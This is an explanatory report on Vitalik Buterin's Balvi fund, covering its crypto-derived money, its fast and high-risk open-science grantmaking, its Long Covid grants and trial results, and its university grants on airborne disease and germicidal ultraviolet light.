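# Balvi's approach to grantmaking: fast, high-risk funding for open-source science

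## What Balvi is, what it says about its approach, and who chooses its grants

Balvi, in full the Balvi Filantropic Fund, pays for Covid research and for defences against future pandemics. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, announced it in January 2022. It has funded vaccine developers, universities, patient groups and small startups in several countries. Buterin wants the work he pays for to be open, so that other people can read, check and build on it.

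### Where the money came from

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin about half of all its tokens without asking him. As Malwa (2026) explains in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, they wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. The price rose so much that his holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. He destroyed about 90% of the tokens, according to Unchained, and gave away most of the rest.

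One of the gifts went to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain network Polygon, had started in April 2021 to help India through its second wave of Covid. Buterin sent it over 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and some other joke currencies that May. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, put the value at an estimated $1.2 billion, though nobody could have sold that many tokens at the quoted price. In an undated interview on The DeSci Podcast (short for "decentralised science"), published by Molecule, Buterin later said that he had expected CryptoRelief to raise $10 million or $20 million before the price collapsed, but that it raised a bit over $400 million. His references to recent events place the interview around the start of 2023.

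CryptoRelief could not spend such a sum as freely as Buterin wished. In January 2022 Nailwal said that he would send back $100 million in USDC, a token whose value tracks the US dollar. According to CoinDesk (2022), his reasons were that the money had come from abroad, that Indian law affected how CryptoRelief spent it, and that as an Indian citizen he had to be extra careful about each project. Buterin, who is not Indian, could fund risky projects quickly. Balvi's high-risk approach therefore began partly as a division of labour, with CryptoRelief handling the slower, more controlled spending.

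In June 2023 the two men committed another $100 million. CryptoRelief supplied $90 million of it from the sale of the same tokens, and Buterin added $10 million of his own. Haig reported in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* that CryptoRelief still held more than $200 million for projects in India. Of the $200 million Buterin has had available to give away in these two rounds, $190 million came from the gift to CryptoRelief. That is roughly two-fifths to a half of what the gift raised, depending on which of Buterin's estimates is used (in 2026 he put the proceeds closer to $500 million).

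### The stated approach, 2022 to 2026

Buterin first stated Balvi's purpose in the January 2022 announcement, where he promised "higher-risk higher-reward" Covid science and relief projects worldwide to complement CryptoRelief's work. He named vaccine research, air filtration and ventilation, and testing as likely subjects, but did not yet mention openness.

In May 2022, Balvi gave $4 million in USDC to the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney for EPIWATCH, software that scans news reports and social media for early signs of an epidemic. In a statement that UNSW (2022) released with the gift, Buterin said that intrusive monitoring is often available only to governments and "other high bidders", and that the public never sees the results. By contrast, he said, researchers and amateurs in any country can improve an open tool that analyses public data and extend it to wherever the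 next outbreak begins. In a 2024 interview, he added that if enough people ran such tools, no single government could hide an outbreak on its own territory.

EPIWATCH is not a clear example of neglected work, though. Its developers had started in 2016 and already had grants from two Australian public funders, the National Health and Medical Research Council and the Medical Research Future Fund. Balvi's money was meant to make the tool available in low- and middle-income countries, in local languages.

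Balvi's fullest description of itself appears in BetaKit's *Vitalik Buterin fund gives financial booster shot to doctor’s startup*, from late summer 2022. It calls Balvi a "scientific investment and direct gifting fund" that moves quickly to support valuable Covid projects. According to the description, institutions and companies tend to miss these projects because the idea is too early or too unconventional, or because nobody stands to profit. The article reported a grant of about $250,000 to Raven, a Toronto startup created by Kashif Pirzada, an emergency doctor. Raven runs a map on which people enter readings from carbon dioxide sensors. A high reading suggests poor ventilation, and so a higher risk of catching Covid there. The map had around 500 users and 900 readings, and the team planned to make it open source with Balvi's support. Raven fits Balvi's description well, since the project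 was small and early and its users paid nothing for the map.

In the Molecule interview, Buterin said that many donors hinder the people they fund by dictating how to spend the money and refusing to pay for overheads. Balvi tried to avoid this by trusting people and processing grants quickly. But he warned that if a funder does this for too long, "grifters" catch up with it. Organisations usually respond to each scandal by adding checks, which eventually stop them from moving into anything new. Buterin's solution was to keep Balvi lean and close it once it had spent its initial pool of money.

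In the June 2023 announcement, Buterin added that he and Nailwal would insist on "maximal viable open-source" for anything they funded, a phrase that CryptoPotato and several other outlets quoted. The word "viable" leaves room for a project that could not survive if it gave everything away, such as a company that needs outside investors to pay for a clinical trial. Buterin did not explain who would judge what is viable, or at what stage.

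The phrase also leaves unclear what has to be open. Anyone can read an open-access paper without paying, but a university may hold a patent on the invention it describes. Work in the public domain is free of exclusive rights. Balvi gave the University of California, San Diego $15 million for a new institute on airborne disease. Attridge reported in *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego* that all the research would be available to the public, but that promise alone does not specify what manufacturers may make.

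In the same posts, Buterin said he preferred medical and infrastructure work to "radical behavior change". Infrastructure meant better ventilation, HEPA filters (which trap very fine particles) and, more experimentally, ultraviolet light to disinfect air. He compared clean air with the clean water that stopped cholera. A safe water supply protects a household without anyone having to think about it every day, and he wanted the same for indoor air. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pledges millions for COVID-19, future pandemic research* (2023) quoted him as asking for solutions that respect people's rights and freedoms and are widely accessible.

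Buterin's other priority was Long Covid, the illness that can last for months or years after an infection. He thought the evidence pointed to an underlying cause of viral persistence, in which the virus survives somewhere in the body.

In the 2024 interview, he explained more fully why he avoided an approach based on behaviour change. He thought it was legitimate for people sick of lockdowns to want ordinary life back, but said they had then stopped thinking about the problem at all. Measures that required no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most were still not happening, he said.

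He had named this outlook "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" variously for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers and do not concentrate power. Disinfecting indoor air is a standard example. Balvi was almost two years old when the essay appeared, so d/acc cannot have guided its early grants. It is more plausible that Balvi's work influenced d/acc.

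Buterin used the label in March 2026 for Balvi's grant to PopVax, a vaccine developer that was preparing its open-source Covid vaccine for trials in Australia. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reported his argument that such vaccines let the whole world take part in manufacturing them and understanding their medical properties. His point about understanding echoes his June 2023 request that the work he funds be open to public scrutiny. Public scrutiny matters more for a medicine than for a map of carbon dioxide readings, because people have to decide whether to put the medicine in their bodies.

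The same month, he criticised an alternative approach to biological safety, which builds restrictions into AI models and into machines that synthesise biological material. Malwa reported that he called it "very fragile", since people can work around the restrictions. He also objected that governments exempt their own security agencies from such rules, although pathogens might leak from state laboratories too.

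### Public goods and long shots

Buterin's case for donating to science rests on the economic problem of public goods, which many people can use at once and nobody can easily charge for. For example, any number of hospitals can use a published discovery about how a virus spreads without paying the discoverer. Markets therefore fund too little of this kind of work. In the Molecule interview, Buterin said this problem probably slows scientific progress more than anything else. He said every funder is small on a global scale and gets back at most a few percent of the benefit of what it funds, perhaps only a fraction of one percent.

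A funder that cares only about its own return and captures 1% of a project's total benefit will pay only if the benefit is at least 100 times the cost. If it captures 0.01%, the benefit has to be at least 10,000 times the cost. Buterin used these two ratios and said that going from funding only projects that return 10,000 to 1 to funding everything above 100 to 1 would already be a huge amount of progress. Even then, a great deal of good research would go unfunded, because any project that returns more than it costs is worth having for the world as a whole. The ratios are illustrations, since nobody can measure the benefit of an experiment before someone has done it.

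Patents usually help inventors attract investment by letting them charge for their inventions. Buterin's openness rule gives up some of that advantage. A company that must let rivals copy its vaccine has less to offer investors, so a funder that requires openness makes its own gifts more necessary.

Governments also fund public goods, so a defender of Balvi has to explain why that funding is not enough. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, which describes a Covid research programme that also promised speed, lists complaints about existing funding. It says that most mainstream science funding takes six to nine months or longer to arrive, and that leading researchers spend between a quarter and a half of their time writing applications. It adds that restrictions on public money make it a poor fit for experiments, while private funders wait until there is something to sell. This is a pitch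 for a competing model and should be read as one. Delay is still a serious problem in an epidemic, because a research question chosen in spring may be out of date by winter.

Taking risks needs a separate justification, which a hypothetical example provides. A donor makes ten grants of $3 million, each with a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth $100 million and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Each grant has an expected benefit of $10 million, so the donor spends $30 million for a total expected benefit of $100 million. Yet the chance that all ten fail is about 35% (0.9^10). The most likely outcome, with a probability of about 39%, is that nine fail and one produces a benefit worth more than the donor spent on all ten, so someone who reviewed the grants one at a time would see mostly waste.

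With a larger pool of $100 million, the donor could make 33 such grants, and the chance that all of them fail would drop to about 3%. But this holds only if the grants succeed or fail independently. If all 33 rested on one hypothesis with a 10% chance of being right, the expected benefit would stay the same, but the chance of getting nothing would be 90%. This is a real concern for the Long Covid grants because Buterin is confident in the viral persistence hypothesis.

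The odds of success are also guesses. At a 3% chance of success per grant, the donor in the example only breaks even, and at 2% the programme loses money on average. A wrong guess could take many grants to detect. The probability of ten failures in a row is 35% if the true chance of success is 10%, and 82% if it is 2%, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the chance is the lower one.

### Who decides

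Buterin chooses Balvi's grants with help from others. In January 2022 he wrote that he would "personally deploy" the money with the help of science advisers, and that he had co-founded Balvi to direct it. BetaKit described the fund as a way to manage that process on his behalf. Buterin told the podcast that he worked on it with "some other people who are into infectious disease science". Nailwal, in Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*, praised the projects that Buterin "and his team" had funded. The co-founders, advisers and team may be the same few people. Neither man named them in these statements or said whether they can overrule Buterin.

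Nailwal had a say at one point. Buterin wrote in June 2023 that he and Nailwal had "jointly concluded" that the earlier projects deserved further grants. Buterin could hardly have gone ahead alone, since $90 million of the new money belonged to CryptoRelief.

Balvi has kept its funds in a multisignature wallet, a cryptocurrency account that pays out only when several key holders approve. Unchained reported the same arrangement for the 2023 money. Buterin told the podcast that requiring several approvals was meant to prevent theft. He said it added a little bureaucracy, but payments still arrived instantly and with far less trouble than international bank transfers. He published the wallet's address, so anyone can look up the amounts and dates of payments, but not why Balvi chose a project or what it turned down. The key holders' identities are not public, and nothing in Buterin's description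 suggests that they review the science.

It is also unclear how projects come to Balvi's attention. Neither the announcement nor the fund's description of itself mentions an application form, a deadline or criteria beyond the general ones. Buterin said Balvi could fund work in Thailand, Britain, China and Latin America only because of the international contacts he had made over years of travelling in the cryptocurrency world, which suggests that Balvi found many of its projects through personal networks. In at least one case, Balvi let a panel of Long Covid patients choose the recipients.

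It is also unclear whether Balvi ever takes a share in the companies it supports. The phrase "scientific investment" suggests that it might, while "direct gifting" and the Raven grant suggest gifts with no equity in return. Fundable's *Balvi Fund*, an entry in a commercial database of investors, lists one investment without naming the company, which is not enough to show that Balvi holds equity in any company.

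Buterin also set up Kanro, a second philanthropic fund for open-source science, which made some of the follow-on grants to work that Balvi had supported first. The two funds share a purpose, but their grants are separate. Press reports of the $200 million in June 2023 mostly describe it as going to Buterin for projects he had chosen, without assigning it to either fund. The full amount therefore can't be assumed to be Balvi's budget.

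The argument for letting one donor decide is that Balvi funds long shots. Each of nine committee members can find a sound reason to reject a project that will probably fail, and a vote tends to select projects nobody objects to. One person can accept the odds, approve a grant within days and require openness every time. A sole decision-maker also keeps control of what the money is for. Buterin gave the other half of his remaining Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The institute raised roughly $500 million from them and, as Malwa reported, moved into political campaigning that Buterin fears could have authoritarian results. He could do little except complain. He made the complaint public only in 2026, so it does not explain how he designed Balvi, but it does show that donors who leave the decisions to others risk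 seeing their money used in ways they oppose.

But if Buterin is wrong about a scientific question, the error affects every grant that depends on it, and advisers he picked himself may share it. He may also never hear of a scientist outside his circle. Because a fund like this expects most of its grants to fail, almost any record of failure is consistent with good choices. Outsiders could judge those choices better if they had the reasons for each grant and an account of how it turned out, including the failures.

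Buterin has conceded part of this, telling the podcast that quick, trusting grants are "not always the right approach for the long term" and suit a newcomer who wants to help many people fast. His safeguard was that Balvi would spend its money and close. But he and Nailwal put up a second $100 million, probably within months of that interview.

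## Long Covid grants: speed, and letting patients choose

One of Balvi's first grants let patients decide which research to fund. In April 2022 the Patient-Led Research Collaborative (2022), a group of researchers who have Long Covid or similar illnesses, announced that Balvi had given it $3 million. It planned to award $2 million to outside scientists and spend $1 million on four projects of its own. These were a study of reinfection, a study of patients' quality of life in a low- or middle-income country, an attempt to sort Long Covid into subtypes, and a quarterly publication of research ideas from patients. The amount for outside scientists grew to $4.8 million that summer.

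### How the patients chose

Balvi chose the Patient-Led Research Collaborative as a regranter and backed its plan for a biomedical fund. The Collaborative then wrote the call for proposals, and a panel of 15 patients picked the winners. Hannah Davis, a co-founder of the Collaborative, described the process in its *PLRF Webinar 2025 transcript* (2025). The panellists had backgrounds in fields such as immunology, neuroscience and biostatistics. They scored each proposal on its design, its likely impact, the team's knowledge of illnesses that follow infections, and its plans for involving patients. They also gave credit for open science, diversity, topics that patients considered neglected, and comparisons of Long Covid with related illnesses.

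Buterin's confidence in viral persistence therefore had no direct influence on the awards. The Patient-Led Research Collaborative (2022) announced nine winning projects that November, and none had testing that idea as its stated aim.

The patients also ruled out funding for surveys, prevalence studies, behavioural therapies and graded exercise, in which patients gradually do more physical activity. Many people with Long Covid get worse after exertion, a symptom called post-exertional malaise. RECOVER, the Long Covid programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), planned an exercise trial anyway. According to MuckRock's *The NIH has poured $1 billion into long Covid research*, patients and some of the programme's own advisers warned that it could do harm, and the organisers began to revise it. The Collaborative's rule avoided that dispute, but it also meant the fund could not test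 whether careful exercise might help patients who do not have post-exertional malaise.

By December 2025 the list had changed. The table is based on the Patient-Led Research Collaborative's *Patient-Led Research Fund, Award B30 2025 Project Updates* (2025). ME/CFS is myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome, an older diagnosis that overlaps heavily with Long Covid.

| Project | Where | Position in December 2025 |
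|---|---|---|
| Trial of an antibody against the virus | University of California, San Francisco | Trial and main analysis finished |
| Muscle changes after exertion | Two Amsterdam universities | One paper published, another under review |
| Exhausted immune cells | University of Massachusetts | Finished; one paper |
| Profiling of immune cells | HiFiBiO and University of Massachusetts | Laboratory work finished |
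| Gut microbes | Vassar College | All samples collected |
| Unrefreshing sleep | Harvard Medical School | One participant short of 45 |
| Spinal surgery for ME/CFS | Bragée clinic, Stockholm | Two patients treated |
| Computer search for existing drugs | Massachusetts General Hospital | Finished; three papers |
| Microclots (tiny abnormal clots in the blood) | British and South African universities | Finished; two preprints |
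| Chemical changes to DNA | Montreal and partners | Two papers under review |

The Amsterdam project adds evidence to an old argument about whether patients are weak mainly because they are inactive. Its researchers compared patients' muscles with those of volunteers who had spent 60 days in bed for an earlier European Space Agency study. After bed rest, the volunteers had smaller muscle fibres and fewer mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, but their remaining mitochondria worked about as well as before. The patients had kept their muscle mass, but their mitochondria worked less well. This is good evidence that inactivity is not the whole explanation, although two months in bed is an imperfect stand-in for years of illness.

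Other results are harder to interpret. The Massachusetts team found that CD8 T cells, a type of immune cell, worked poorly in both Long Covid and ME/CFS. It also reported that patients improved on an inhaled treatment, but mentioned no placebo group. Both Stockholm surgery patients improved considerably, but two patients are far too few to tell whether the operation helps. Solve M.E. (2026), a patient charity, is funding a follow-up by researchers from both immune-cell projects.

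A trial of low-dose naltrexone, an addiction drug that may reduce inflammation, was on the 2022 list but is now missing. The Collaborative does not explain why in its update. The trial fitted Buterin's public-goods argument unusually well, because naltrexone has been on the market for decades and drug companies therefore have little reason to pay for a large trial.

The fund also required its teams to make their findings public. The Montreal group, which says it has identified drug targets and a marker of severity, left the specifics out of the public update and offered them on request. Scientists often withhold details while a journal reviews their paper, so this may only be a delay.

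### PolyBio and the persistence hypothesis

Balvi's larger Long Covid grant backed a single hypothesis. The $15 million went in September 2022 to a new research initiative at the PolyBio Research Foundation, an American nonprofit. Amy Proal, the microbiologist who leads its science, told Cyprus Mail that researchers first had to learn whether patients still had the virus in their bodies (*Top scientists join forces to study leading theory behind long COVID*, 2022).

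Henry Scott-Green, a Google product manager with Long Covid who helped found the initiative, told TechCrunch that Balvi and Buterin had contacted Proal to ask about supporting her work. Other donors already knew of Proal. Solve M.E.'s *$15 Million Long Covid Research Venture Has Roots in Solve M.E* says the charity had awarded grants to both of PolyBio's founders in 2019. The family foundation of Patrick Soon-Shiong, a biotech billionaire, had also promised the initiative money.

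In November 2023 Kanro, Buterin's other science fund, gave a second $15 million. (Gina Assaf, another co-founder of the Collaborative, has described Kanro as Balvi's new name, but Buterin was still using the name Balvi in 2026.) In the PolyBio Research Foundation's announcement (2023), Buterin called viral persistence "the deep cause of Long Covid", and Proal said the mechanisms of the illness were "not a mystery".

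PolyBio regrants too, but it designs many of the projects itself, then builds teams to carry them out. Its consortium includes Harvard, Johns Hopkins, the University of Pennsylvania and the Karolinska Institute. Proal explained in POZ's *PolyBio announces $15 million Long COVID research funding* that one laboratory can collect samples from a patient and send them to specialists elsewhere for different tests. The other laboratories avoid the paperwork of recruiting their own patients, and the consortium learns much more about each person.

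GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that PolyBio gave Yale $575,000 to study how the virus survives in tissue and to test treatments in mice. PolyBio has many donors, so this money may not all be Buterin's. Mount Sinai in New York received a larger grant of $2.6 million (Mount Sinai, 2024). It paid for two clinical trials, free courses for doctors, and air filters and ultraviolet lamps to protect patients at the hospital's Long Covid centre. One trial tests two HIV drugs, Truvada and maraviroc, and the other tests lumbrokinase, an enzyme that might break down microclots.

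The HIV drug trial has grown larger and slowed down. The Sick Times' *PolyBio announces $15 million in Long Covid research funding* (2024) reported a plan to enroll 40 patients. By March 2026, the target was 90 and the hospital was still recruiting, according to DecenTrialz's trial listing, *Investigating HIV Antiviral Drugs Tenofovir Disoproxil/Emtricitabine and Selzentry in Adults*.

### The antibody trial

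The most direct test of the persistence hypothesis was the San Francisco trial, which the patients' fund had added after its first nine awards. *SARS-CoV-2-specific monoclonal antibody AER002 in Long COVID* (Peluso, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 24 people received one infusion of an antibody that attaches to the virus's spike protein and another 12 received a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had received which. If leftover virus was causing the illness and the antibody cleared it, the treated group should have improved more.

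The treated patients did no better than those on placebo. After 90 days, the treated group averaged 40.9 on a scale of physical health on which the general population averages 50, and the placebo group averaged 45.0. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half of the treated patients felt that they had improved, compared with three-quarters of those on placebo.

This result is disappointing for the hypothesis but does not refute it, because the researchers had no reliable way to pick patients who still carried the virus. About half of the participants had a gut biopsy beforehand, and only one biopsy contained viral RNA. That patient received the antibody, improved, and had no detectable RNA afterwards. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. Peluso and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 40% of people carry viral remnants in the months after Covid. If the same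 share applied here, only about 2 to 10 of the 24 treated patients had viral remnants for the antibody to clear. The share may have been even lower, since the typical participant had caught the virus two years earlier.

A separate trial by RECOVER found that 15 or 25 days of the antiviral Paxlovid did not help either. Paxlovid stops the virus from copying itself, so it might not help if viral proteins or inactive fragments cause the illness. Both results could therefore be consistent with the hypothesis, but it becomes harder to test if every negative result can be explained this way. In May 2026, one researcher at PolyBio's meeting was still trying to establish whether intact virus persists in patients at all, according to The Sick Times' *PolyBio’s Spring 2026 symposium* (2026).

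Buterin's funds gave PolyBio $30 million, about six times what the patient panel had to award. Some of PolyBio's work, including the sample collection and the clean-air equipment, would be useful even if persistence turned out to be a minor cause. But the patients spread their money across projects on muscles, sleep, microbes, clotting and immune cells, so they depended far less on one idea being right. Their 15-person panel also backed spinal surgery as a treatment for a chronic illness, which is evidence against the view that committees avoid risk.

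### How fast the money moved

Balvi and its two grantees announced these grants without giving the dates of first contact, decision or payment. Balvi's public wallet shows only the payments, not when first contact or the decision took place.

Davis said the patient fund took eight months from the original idea to funding the scientists. If she was counting up to the awards of November 2022, the idea dates from about March. The Collaborative announced Balvi's support on 22 April, so Balvi probably agreed to this first grant within weeks. Setting up the panel and choosing the projects would then have taken about seven months.

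Fast Grants published much more about its speed. The economist Tyler Cowen and the technology executive Patrick Collison started this Covid research programme in April 2020 with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. They wrote in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* that scientists could fill in the application in under 30 minutes and would get a decision within 48 hours. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, handled the applications. At least three looked at each winning project, but they did not have to agree. The first round drew about 4,000 applications and, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, produced 127 awards worth $21 million. Decisions in later rounds took two weeks.

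*A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) gives the dates for one Fast Grant. Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician, applied on 6 April 2020, heard on 16 April that he had succeeded, and had the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days, well over 48 hours but far faster than the NIH, which typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide, according to the Fast Grants founders. The patient fund's eight months, about 240 days, falls within that range, although the Collaborative had to create the fund in that time.

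RECOVER was slower to start treatment trials, where patients most wanted speed. Congress gave it $1.15 billion, but by April 2023 it had not enrolled anyone in a treatment trial, and the expected start of those trials had slipped from autumn 2022 to summer 2023. The NIH replied that it had chosen a large programme so that researchers could share data and methods across different groups of patients. The planned trials had 300 to 900 participants each, which makes a negative result far more informative than one from 36 people. The NIH later counted eight trials of 13 treatments, and by mid-2026 RECOVER had begun enrolling patients in one of four further studies (RECOVER, 2026). Public funding can also speed up, as it did in August 2025, when RECOVER offered money for new laboratory studies within six months of an application.

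Quick funding did not put the San Francisco trial far ahead. It enrolled its first patients in July 2023, about when RECOVER expected to start. Peluso presented the main result in May 2025, as The Sick Times' *Research updates, May 20* (2025) reported, and the paper appeared in September 2026. A funder can save a few months at the start but can do little to shorten the years that follow. Fast Grants had a similar problem. University ethics boards took so long that few of the drug trials it had funded in the United States went ahead.

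Even so, delay damaged this trial. The antibody worked poorly against variants that spread after August 2022, so the researchers could accept only people whose Long Covid came from an earlier infection. A third of the participants had since caught the virus again, possibly a variant the antibody could not neutralise. An earlier trial would have had patients closer to their original infection and fewer reinfections to confuse the result.

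### Whether speed costs rigour

According to InfluenceWatch, several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that Fast Grants' two-day reviews would produce well-designed studies. Hurried reviewers may miss statistical flaws or favor famous names. Fast Grants did not score applicants on their institution, but a large share of its money went to leading universities.

The founders of Fast Grants replied that they worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, and doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. They conceded that 48 hours would not suit every situation. Quick approval evidently did not prevent rigorous research, since their largest award went to the TOGETHER trial. This big placebo-controlled study found that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions for Covid by up to 30%.

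A few successes don't show that fast funding works better, because slow funders have successes too. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64% said their work would not have happened without the grant. But they were describing a programme that had just funded them, and its founders thought most might have found money elsewhere eventually. In *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research* (Stiffman, 2023), Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed such experiments but said that efforts to improve science usually lack good evidence of whether they have worked. A proper test would send the same applications to a fast panel and a slow one, fund some of each panel's choices, and compare the results years later.

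The Long Covid grants offer only indirect evidence about the effects of speed. The patient panel took months and used detailed criteria, so its weaker projects can't be blamed on haste. Balvi may have chosen PolyBio much more quickly, and no public record shows that it compared PolyBio with rival proposals. A stricter reviewer might have insisted on delaying the antibody trial until a test could identify patients with persistent virus. In September 2026, Peluso and colleagues wrote that no validated test was yet available.

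## University grants on airborne disease: what open terms require

Universities usually own what their staff invent and often patent it, so Balvi's gifts to them show how its commitment to openness works in practice. The clearest terms came with Balvi's $15 million gift to the University of California, San Diego in March 2023. The money created the Meta-Institute for Airborne Disease in a Changing Climate, which studies germs and pollutants in the air. Kimberly Prather, an atmospheric chemist, and Rommie Amaro, a computational chemist, direct it, according to CAICE, a San Diego research centre that Prather founded.

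### What San Diego promised

Under terms reported by Times of San Diego, the institute will publish Balvi-funded research in open-access journals and put reports and other data online. It will also place in the public domain any intellectual property in research equipment and instruments it develops with Balvi's money.

The public-domain promise is the most open term, since it lets any company make and sell a new air sampler without permission or a fee. But the terms do not cover drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests that might come out of the research, and they do not mention software, although Amaro's field is computational. They set no deadline for releasing data. It is also unclear what happens to an invention that Balvi only partly paid for, or who decides what counts as equipment. A device that detects a virus in the air, for example, could be both a research instrument and a diagnostic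 test. These terms apply to one grant and are not a standard contract for all of Balvi's grants.

About $1.08 million of the gift went to the University of Minnesota to design air samplers, according to the university's *ME Professor Chris Hogan Part of $15M Donation for Research*. Air usually contains very few infectious particles, so researchers have to sample a lot of it to find any. If that takes too long, the germs may die before anyone can analyse them. Hogan wants samplers that take in thousands of litres a minute and collect the particles in a small volume of liquid. The public-domain promise covers this kind of equipment, so a published design that any workshop could build would be the best evidence that San Diego has kept that promise.

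One of the institute's most prominent studies was about sewage gas, not infection. For three weeks in August and September 2024, researchers measured gases near the Tijuana River, which carries sewage into southern San Diego. *Heavily polluted Tijuana River drives regional air quality crisis*, published in *Science* in August 2025, reports that hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that smells of rotten eggs, peaked at 4,500 parts per billion at night. Typical levels in cities are below 1 part per billion. Balvi paid for the study jointly with the US National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to UCAR's *Study shows Tijuana River water pollutes the air*.

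San Diego State University's *Tijuana River's toxic water pollutes the air* (2025) describes how the team traced the gas to the river. Levels fell quickly after the water was diverted. Computer models could reproduce the measured pattern only if the river was the source, and residents complained most about the smell on the days with the highest readings. This is strong evidence that the gas came from the river, but three weeks of measurements cannot show how years of exposure affect people's health. The researchers have since been asking residents about their sleep and health.

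The Airborne Institute has done more than a minimal reading of its promise about data would require. Its *Hydrogen Sulfide Data* page shows one-minute averages from two monitoring sites and updates every five minutes. Its choice of *Science* fits the terms less well, because *Science* is mainly a subscription journal, although it lets authors post their accepted manuscripts in public repositories. A free copy there would serve readers just as well, but posting one is not quite the same as publishing in an open-access journal.

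### Patents, and who pays for the product

American universities have a strong incentive to patent. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets them own inventions from federally funded research. A university typically requires its researchers to hand over their rights, licenses the patent to a company, often exclusively, and shares the income with the inventors. Prather's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists five patents on instruments for environmental chemistry. Her best-known invention, which analyses individual airborne particles as they arrive, won a prize for innovative products in 1999.

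San Diego can keep its promise by publishing a design and not applying for a patent. Publication also makes it much harder for anyone else to patent the same design later, because a patent has to cover something new. But a company could still patent an improvement, and if a new sampler used a part that someone had already patented, manufacturers would need a licence for that part. The federal government can also claim an invention it helped to fund if the university gives up its own claim.

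A more basic objection is that perhaps no one will pay to turn an open design into a product. Suppose that testing, certification and factory tooling for a new sampler cost $2 million. A company with exclusive rights that made a profit of $500 on each sampler would recover its costs after 4,000 sales. If rivals could copy the finished product and competition cut the profit to $100, the company would have to sell 20,000. Few laboratories need such a device, so the company might never develop it.

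If a grant covers $1.5 million of the $2 million, the company breaks even after 5,000 sales, even at the lower profit. It can also earn money from servicing, a head start over its rivals or patents on its own improvements. Some laboratories could build the sampler themselves. These arguments are fairly convincing for research instruments, where the remaining costs are modest, but much weaker for vaccines, which need expensive clinical trials.

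Germicidal ultraviolet lamps offer some evidence that companies will sell a product without exclusive rights to the method behind it. The basic method is far too old for anyone to patent, yet many companies sell the lamps, though some may have patents on their particular designs. *Radiometric Testing of Germicidal UV Products, Round 1* (2026) covers 13 products that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, bought over a few months in 2022. Finding buyers has been a larger problem for manufacturers than the lack of exclusive rights. Inside Lighting's *GUV Isn't the Whole Answer, But It's Still an Answer* (January 2026) described adoption as modest.

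### Ultraviolet light at Maryland

Balvi gave the University of Maryland $9.4 million to help bring these lamps into wider use. Donald Milton, an expert on how respiratory viruses spread between people, leads the project. *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* (Blake, 2022) announced the gift on 1 November 2022 and described the planned research, but mentioned no conditions about patents or publishing like those at San Diego.

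Ultraviolet light at certain wavelengths stops germs from multiplying by damaging their genetic material. Traditional lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can also burn skin and eyes, so installers often aim the beam above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry germs through it. A newer type, far-UVC, uses wavelengths of 200 to 240 nanometres. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, explained in 2023 that dead cells in the outer layer of skin absorb most of this light, so it may be safe to shine directly into occupied rooms.

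Milton has written that germicidal lamps can kill half of the germs floating in a room every two minutes or less. At that rate, about 3% would be left after ten minutes (0.5^5) if nobody breathed out any more. Halving the germs every two minutes is equivalent to supplying about 21 roomfuls of clean air an hour (30 × ln 2). If an infected person keeps adding germs to a room that already gets three roomfuls an hour, the lamps would lower the steady level of germs by about 87%, because the total rises from 3 to nearly 24. This assumes that the air mixes well, which it often does not.

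The lamps fit Buterin's preference for infrastructure over behaviour change, since they protect even people who refuse every other precaution. Milton made a similar case in the announcement, saying Covid had shown the need to control infections "without shutting down social and economic activities". But someone still has to buy, install and maintain the lamps, and the people under them have to believe the lamps are safe.

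Blake also repeated Balvi's general description of its projects as ones that others overlook because they are "too early", which only partly fits ultraviolet light. *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light Can Kill Airborne Viruses Indoors Before They Infect* summarises an article in which Milton and two colleagues argued that researchers had studied the technology for decades and that people could now use it safely. Only the attempt to put it in ordinary buildings was early. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was still asking how much far-UVC reduces actual infections, whether it creates harmful ozone indoors, and how its cost compares with that of other measures. Milton's argument for investing before the next pandemic also explains the lack of commercial interest, since most buyers are unlikely to think about airborne viruses until an outbreak has begun.

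By 2026, Balvi had funded an information hub on germicidal ultraviolet light. The University of Maryland team includes a specialist in health literacy, and one of its studies evaluates ways to explain the lamps to the public. The hub's page about the team lists no findings, so it is hard to judge what the $9.4 million has achieved.

Evidence about the lamps themselves is mixed. *Evaluating GUV* (DiLouie, 2025) describes a field study that found 15 installations effective and safe. But a clinical trial had only limited success, according to CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness* (2025). Both results could be right, because a lamp can clean the air in one room while people catch the same virus somewhere else.

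### EPIWATCH and two meanings of "open source"

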